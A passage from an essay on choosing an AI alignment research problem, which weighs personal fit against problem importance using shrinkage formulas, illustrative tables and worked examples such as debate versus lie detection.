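Treating debate and lie detection as about equally important is less reasonable if the stakes differ. Suppose debate matters only if AI systems become far more capable than their overseers, and preventing a disaster in that world is worth three times as much as preventing one in the world where lie detection matters. If debate has a 45% chance of being the problem that matters, its expected value is 3 × 0.45 = 1.35, compared with 0.55 for lie detection. Debate would then be about 2.5 times as valuable, even though it is less likely to matter.

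### Which judgement is more accurate

A researcher probably judges a problem's importance less accurately than her fit for it, because she gets less feedback on importance. A specialist can grade her proofs, but she won't learn within a month whether debate was twice as important, and she may never learn. Even when authors had the easier task of ranking their own finished papers, their rankings correlated with citations at only roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

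An advantage of evidence about importance is that researchers can pool it. Everyone choosing between debate and lie detection faces the same question, so they can share surveys, arguments and new results. If an experiment shows that lie detectors stop working after further training, all of them have reason to consider the present detectors less important. A researcher's failed proof is evidence only about her own fit and, to a small extent, the fit of people with a similar background.

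How much pooling helps depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If n people each judge with accuracy r, and their judgements correlate with one another at ρ, the average has an accuracy of

r√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

No one has measured r for importance, so the figures for it below are only illustrative.

| Judgement | n | r | ρ | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her fit, according to five advisers | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
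| Importance, with mostly independent errors | 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Importance, with widely shared errors | 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

Fifty poor judges of importance do better than five fair judges of fit if their errors are mostly independent, but worse if the errors are widely shared. Alignment research seems closer to the shared case. Researchers know one another's preferences well, and Perez values working among people whose interests draw him towards good problems. That is a sensible way to learn, but it means that a survey of fifty researchers contains far fewer than fifty independent opinions.

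She will therefore learn more from people who reached their views independently, such as a debate theorist who has left the field or an interpretability researcher who has become sceptical of lie detectors. Their reasons will be more useful to her than their ratings, because she can check whether a reason still holds. For example, some reasons behind the 2025 ratings may no longer hold now that AI agents can do more of the work on problems with a clear measure of success.

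Shared rankings can also become outdated when people act on them. If a survey leads many newcomers to its top-ranked problem, that problem becomes less neglected, and so less important for the next person to work on. That person should check how many people have started working on each problem since the survey closed.

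## Weighing fit against importance

The researcher estimates that lie detection suits them twice as well as debate, and that debate is twice as important. These advantages cancel out if the two estimates are equally trustworthy. Most people don't make both estimates and follow a simpler rule. They choose the problem that suits them best, or the most important one, or they shortlist important problems and choose the one on the list that suits them best.

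### Fit first

Ngo argues in *AGI safety career advice* that the difference between a great and a mediocre fit far outweighs most other differences between jobs. Yet he also writes that most research projects fail, and so do most research directions. If a few directions will produce most of the value, the choice of direction matters a great deal.

He seems to accept this in practice. He names scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and alignment theory as the most promising kinds of alignment research, and he lists several directions he thinks newcomers overrate. One of these is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by watching what they do. So he has judged some problems by importance before he tells people to choose by fit.

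In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith focuses on fit because people disagree about which work is most valuable. He thinks most people in the field see good work to do in both theory and experiments, so a newcomer can become excellent at whichever suits them and form a view about particular problems along the way. His one exception is that anyone who could set good new research agendas should do so.

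But disagreement alone is not enough reason to suspend judgement, as Brewer points out in *two views on impact*. A researcher can still use an uncertain opinion about importance, as long as she gives it less weight. Brewer also considers whether disagreement among thoughtful people is a sign that the options don't differ much. This seems doubtful, because people can disagree just as much about large differences that nobody can measure.

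A stronger argument in Brewer's essay is that people are rarely excellent at work they don't care about, and that where a person ranks among their peers can easily outweigh up to a tenfold difference in importance. But people often care about features of a job that several problems may share, such as quick feedback or a close team. Someone who loves lie detection because experiments give same-day answers might love evaluation work too.

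Fit also affects what a person can do later. 80,000 Hours argues that success in almost any field brings connections, credibility and money, and gives the example of Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who used her social media following to promote nuclear energy. The researcher could become known for lie detection and use her reputation to start a debate project. This benefit is largest if she does move, but many people stay in the field where they succeeded.

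### Importance first

Another approach is to rank problems by how much good a person would do if they turned out to be very good at working on them, then start at the top and move down only with good evidence of a poor fit. The best argument for this is that importance may differ by far more than fit, and that people often can't tell whether they would be good at something until they try. Adding 0.01% to the work on one problem does more good than adding 0.1% to the work on another if the first problem is more than ten times as valuable.

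The weakness of this approach is that the top of the list can change quickly. One advocate argued in 2022 that many people early in their careers should try technical alignment research for at least a few months. By May 2023, the same person thought most of them should work on AI governance instead, because governance now looked more tractable and alignment research less so. The advocate still stood by much of the earlier reasoning. But anyone who had started a doctorate because of the first ranking would have had several years left.

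The best-known case for importance is Hamming's *You and Your Research* (1986). Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, argued that scientists who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. He used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. One of them, Dave McCall, thought about the question all summer. McCall later became head of his department and a member of the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard the others mentioned again.

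The story is weak evidence for choosing a more important problem, because McCall told Hamming that he hadn't changed his research. Hamming's talk also draws mostly on scientists who succeeded. Many others may have picked an important problem and made no progress.

Hamming's definition of importance is also unusual because it requires "a reasonable attack" on the problem. He says time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems at Bell Labs because nobody had one. Whether an attack is reasonable depends partly on who is attempting it. A theorist may see a promising line of proof that an experimentalist couldn't follow, so his definition already includes some personal fit.

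He adds that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a new way to attack one. He spent Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, on large questions about his field. The researcher could take the lie-detection job, set aside similar time for such questions, and keep debate on her list of important problems in case someone finds an approach that suits an experimentalist.

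A worry specific to alignment is that people may mistake an easy problem for a good fit. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that most people in AI safety work on easy problems rather than plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Quick progress feels like evidence of talent, so choosing by fit could send even more people to easy problems. Defenders of current research reply that much of it sensibly focuses on tractable problems, and that engineers often solve an easier version of a problem first.

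Brewer's main argument against fit is that it would be a surprising coincidence if the work a person finds most exciting were also the work that does the most good. How surprising depends on the number of options. If fit and importance are unrelated, the problem that suits a researcher best is also the most important one half the time when she has two options, and 20% of the time when she has five. She would have no reason to be suspicious if her favourite of two problems also seemed more important. But if nine out of ten people in a research group said that their favourite of five problems was also the most important, most of them would probably be fooling themselves.

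### Shortlist by importance, then choose by fit

80,000 Hours often advises people to identify some high-impact paths first and then choose between them by fit. Its current guide adds that someone with several promising options who can't tell which is best should usually pick the one that suits them best. Choosing in this order avoids the worst mistakes of the other two rules, because people drop very unimportant problems when they make the shortlist and very poor fits when they choose from it.

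It is hard to decide how long the shortlist should be. The 80,000 Hours framework scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. A gap of 4 points between problems gives reasonable confidence that one is more effective to work on, while a gap of 3 points or less (up to about a thirtyfold difference) looks "more like a close call". Two alignment problems will rarely differ by more than that, so fit would decide nearly every choice between them.

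That seems to give fit too much weight. An unreliable estimate of a thirtyfold difference is still some evidence. If estimates of importance have an accuracy of 0.3 and vary about as much as the true values, the estimated thirtyfold difference shrinks to 30^0.3, or about 2.8 times. Few people's fit differs by that much between two problems they could usefully work on.

The top-30% example from 80,000 Hours has a similar problem, because it treats the person's forecast as certain. In that example, the better-suited option can win even if it is only half as valuable. But with a spread of 0.87 and a forecast accuracy of 0.4, people whose forecasts put them in the top 30% produce about 1.4 times the average, and fewer than half of them finish in the top 30%. Their better fit can therefore make up for a 1.4-fold difference in value, but not a twofold one.

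### If one problem matters a million times more

Dickens (2020) presents an extreme version of the importance-first view in *If Causes Differ Astronomically in Cost-Effectiveness, Then Personal Fit In Career Choice Is Unimportant*. In the example, someone extremely well suited to cause B could do as much good there as a donation of $100 million a year, or could take a minimum-wage job and give $100 a year to cause A. If A is more than a million times better than B, the minimum-wage job does more good.

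Dickens doubts that causes differ this much, and concludes that people should pay attention to fit. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman agrees that one cause can't be 10^30 times better than another in expectation, because work on almost anything has side effects on everything else. But he objects that Dickens overlooks smaller differences, of 100 or 1,000 times, which would still outweigh nearly any difference in fit.

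Shulman's point about side effects limits how much problems within alignment can differ in importance. Suppose a year of work on lie detection helps debate 5% as much as a year spent on debate itself, perhaps by giving judges a way to check whether a debater is lying. Then debate can't be more than 20 times as important as lie detection.

A commenter named Buck, whose reply is the most relevant to choosing an alignment problem, agrees that differences between causes normally outweigh fit. But he thinks jobs within a cause are so much closer in effectiveness that fit matters more. This is plausible for jobs as different as research and management, where one person's performance might vary enormously. Between two research problems, the differences in importance and fit are both smaller, and it takes a calculation to see which matters more.

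Robert Wiblin adds that people badly suited to their work can do harm, especially in fields concerned with existential risk. If most people in a field are struggling with work that doesn't suit them, they may also get demoralised and put others off joining.

### Adding the two estimates

These rules differ mainly in how much weight they give each factor. One commenter on *the shortest path between scylla and charybdis* takes a middle position, arguing that researchers should consider their comparative advantage but needn't use it alone to choose between plausible directions. The shrinkage formula makes this precise.

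The good a person does on a problem is its importance multiplied by their fit for it, so the logarithms add. The person has only estimates of each, and should shrink both before adding them. Let s be the number of standard deviations by which an estimate puts a problem above the person's average option. Then

score = (accuracy × spread × s for fit) + (accuracy × spread × s for importance)

and the person should choose the problem with the highest score.

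The weight of each factor is therefore how accurately it can be estimated, multiplied by how much it varies across the options this person is considering. A factor gets little weight if nobody can estimate it or if it hardly varies, even if it scores high on the other measure.

An illustrative person is choosing among five problems. Match effects have the spread of 0.43 used earlier, and the person forecasts them with an accuracy of 0.4. Importance has a spread of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.3. The weights are

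fit: 0.4 × 0.43 ≈ 0.17

importance: 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30

One standard deviation more fit then makes a problem about 1.2 times as good a choice, and one standard deviation more importance makes it about 1.35 times as good. A problem that is two standard deviations better on fit and one worse on importance is a very slightly better choice.

As in the earlier calculation for match effects, choosing the one of five problems that looks best on fit alone multiplies the expected good by e^(1.16 × 0.17), or about 1.2, compared with picking one at random. When the person uses both fit and importance, the spread of the scores is √(0.17² + 0.30²), or about 0.35. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for someone who has already narrowed the list to problems of similar importance, with a spread of 0.5.

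| Rule for choosing among five problems | Importance spread 1.0 | Importance spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit alone | 1.22 times | 1.22 times |
| Importance alone | 1.42 times | 1.19 times |
| Keep the two most important, then choose by fit | 1.41 times | 1.25 times |
| Add both shrunken estimates | 1.50 times | 1.30 times |

With the wider spread, importance is the better single guide. Shortlisting two problems and then choosing by fit does no better than importance alone, because it ignores the difference in importance between the two. When the options are closer in importance, fit is slightly better. Its advantage is probably larger than the table shows, since such problems are also harder to rank by importance. If the accuracy for importance fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the gain from choosing by importance alone would be only about 1.12 times.

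With these accuracies, fit outweighs importance only if the spread of importance is below about 0.57. The guess by 80,000 Hours about measurable solutions within a cause implied a spread between 0.5 and 1.3, so Buck's claim that fit dominates within a cause holds only near the bottom of that range. Rogers-Smith's argument from disagreement instead needs the accuracy for importance to be low. With an importance spread of 1.0, fit outweighs importance if that accuracy is below about 0.17.

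None of the four inputs comes from measurements of alignment researchers, so the figures are for comparing rules, and no one should base a career decision on them. Adding both estimates performs best in both columns, as expected of a rule that uses all the information with the right weights.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats fit and importance as unrelated across a person's options. In alignment they may be negatively related for many people, for example because the most important problems need rare skills. If the two sets of estimates correlated at −0.5, with an importance spread of 1.0, adding both would gain about 1.35 times and using importance alone about 1.28 times. Using fit alone would gain only about 1.03 times, because the problems that suit the person best would usually matter less. If people instead work better on problems they consider important, the correlation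 is positive and all the rules do better.

The five problems are also assumed to be unrelated. If several are variations on the same problem, there is less to gain from choosing carefully.

The calculation further assumes that every option has the same uncertainty left over after the forecast. Under a log-normal distribution, more leftover uncertainty raises the average outcome, because the best outcomes gain more than the worst ones lose. Suppose the leftover spread is 1.2 for debate and 0.8 for lie detection. Debate then gets an extra factor of

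e^((1.2² − 0.8²) ÷ 2) ≈ 1.5

This is a reason to favour risky problems, but it depends on rare outcomes that are hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours goes further and suggests that in the most skewed fields, such as research, a person can roughly ignore everything except outsized success. If trained researchers' output is as unequal as physicists' citations, that is an exaggeration. The top 1% of physicists receive about 7% of the citations, so the other 99% of outcomes would supply most of the expected value.

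Finally, a product of fit and importance can never be negative, so it can't account for harm. If Wiblin is right that a bad fit can do harm, the person should rule out such options before adding up any scores.

### The two job offers

The researcher's fit estimate of 2.0 already includes shrinkage, but her belief that debate matters twice as much is still her raw opinion. If she starts from the assumption that the two problems are equally important, and her judgement of importance has an accuracy of 0.3, the factor shrinks to

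2^0.3 ≈ 1.2

Lie detection is then about 1.6 times as good a choice as debate. The two offers would be equal only if her raw opinion were that debate is ten times as important, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

But her factor of two may already allow for her uncertainty, as in the earlier example of 70% confidence in a tenfold difference. If so, she shouldn't shrink it again, and the two offers are about equal.

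### A graduate facing a skill threshold

The formula works badly for somebody who may not be able to do the work at all, such as a mathematics graduate choosing between alignment theory and building evaluations. *AGI safety career advice* describes theory as even more heavy-tailed than other alignment research, and says it seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions. But even partial success could be very valuable, because theory addresses fundamental problems.

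Suppose he would do 1 unit of good a year on evaluations. He thinks theory is three times as important after shrinkage, but gives himself only a 15% chance of being able to do it. If he can, he will be as productive as on evaluations, and if he can't, he will produce a twentieth as much. His expected output on theory is

3 × (0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.58

so evaluations are better. Theory would have to be more than five times as important to change this. With an accuracy of 0.3, his raw estimate would have to be about 240 times.

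But he can test his ability before he decides. Suppose he spends three months on open theoretical problems and has a specialist grade the results. He has an 80% chance of passing if he has the ability and a 10% chance if he lacks it. If he passes, there is a 59% chance that he can do the work, and he can expect to do about 1.8 units of good a year in theory. If he fails, he builds evaluations. Over a five-year job, including the three months in which he produces nothing, he can expect to do about 1.1 units of good a year.

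That is 11% more than if he had started on evaluations at once, even though he will probably fail the test. So someone who would be wrong to commit to the most important problem can still be right to try it first. He can also start with a test shorter than three months. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with a few hours of reading and conversations, then doing a project of one to four weeks, and only then committing for 2 to 24 months.

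### An engineer with transferable skills

A software engineer has offers from five alignment teams that need much the same work from her. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, some engineering roles require no knowledge of machine learning. They include building frameworks for neural networks too large for one chip, and reorganising code so that colleagues can run experiments faster. Rogers-Smith quotes the view at Anthropic that long experience of writing code is the hard part and that the company can teach the rest.

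Her match effects therefore vary little between the teams. Suppose their spread is 0.15 and her accuracy is again 0.4, which gives fit a weight of 0.06. If importance has a spread of 1.0 and she judges it with an accuracy of 0.3, its weight is 0.3, five times that of fit. The gain would be about 1.07 times from choosing by fit alone, 1.42 times from importance alone, and 1.43 times from both together.

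She should spend nearly all her effort working out which team's problem matters most. Doubling the accuracy of her fit estimates from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise her gain only from 1.43 to about 1.46 times. Raising the accuracy of her importance estimates from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise it to about 1.6 times.

Claire Zabel, commenting in 2023 on *Test fit for roles / job types / work types, not cause areas*, gives similar advice for people in general. She thinks they do better if they first find out which broad kinds of activity they are good at and enjoy, and then ask where those skills would do the most good. Her evidence is informal and comes from watching many careers over ten years. The advice fits the engineer's case well, but it fits the graduate's less well because he doesn't know how good he is at theory.

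### When two people could swap

People who disagree about which cause is most important may also be able to swap causes. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of Allison, who has a machine learning doctorate but thinks animal suffering is the most important cause, and Bettina, who has campaigned for farm animals but now thinks AI matters more. Each would do better work on the cause the other prefers.

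Suppose Allison and Bettina are each twice as productive on the other's preferred cause as on their own, and each thinks her own preferred cause is three times as important. If both work on their preferred causes, then by Allison's estimate she does 3 units of good and Bettina does 1, for a total of 4. If they swap, Allison does 2 and Bettina does 6, for a total of 8. The totals are the same by Bettina's estimate. But if only Allison switches, the total by her estimate falls to 3, so neither has a reason to switch unless the other does too.

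The post discusses the objection that people won't excel at work they don't consider the most valuable. This is less of a worry within alignment, where both people want to make AI systems safe and disagree only about how. Finding a partner is harder. In a comment on Dickens's essay, William Kiely suggests that a person should perhaps act as if a suitable partner exists, even if they haven't found one. That is riskier, because if nobody returns the favour, the person has just chosen a problem they think matters less.

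### Common errors

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to shrink one estimate but not the other. The sign is that a person has revised their view of their fit several times, after tests and advice, but still holds their original opinion about importance.

Another mistake is to count one fact twice. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* warns that a highly neglected problem can score well on both neglectedness and importance because it remains serious only as long as people neglect it. A researcher makes a similar mistake if she counts the fast pace of lie-detection experiments as both tractability and fit. She can check for this by asking whether a typical colleague would progress just as fast.

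People also compare narrow options with broad ones. 80,000 Hours points out that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, so "combating malaria" seems more pressing than "global health". A researcher who compares one promising lie-detection project with debate theory as a whole will favour lie detection for the same reason. She should compare it with the best debate project she could join.

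People who compare themselves only with their friends may misjudge their fit. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* notes that people mostly spend time with others like themselves, so someone surrounded by excellent programmers may think of programming as a weakness. If their opinion of their ability changes when they change teams, that is a sign of this mistake. The right comparison also shifts as new people arrive. One comment on the post describes someone who takes an operations job because the field is short of operations staff, even though they are better at research. When a better operations manager joins later, the first person may find it hard to move back to research.

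Some people use fit to defend a plan they had already made. They say they have studied a subject and feel motivated by it, so it must be where they can do the most good. If a person estimated their fit for only one problem, or only after choosing it, the estimate probably did not influence the decision. A useful check is to ask whether they would accept equally good evidence in favour of a problem they find dull.

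Point systems can hide a skill threshold. On the scale used by 80,000 Hours, fit can add at most 4 points, so a problem that scores 5 points higher on importance always ranks higher, even for a person who could contribute nothing to it. 80,000 Hours says that a person who finds an area totally demotivating will have almost no impact there, so anyone using the scale should rule out such areas first.

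People can spend months on a choice that is nearly a tie. 80,000 Hours suggests investigating until the best guess stops changing or the time set aside runs out, then going with that guess even if it still feels uncertain. If the researcher's two scores are within 10% of each other and she would need three months to tell which option is better, she would lose 5% of a five-year job to gain at most 10%, and she might still pick the wrong one.
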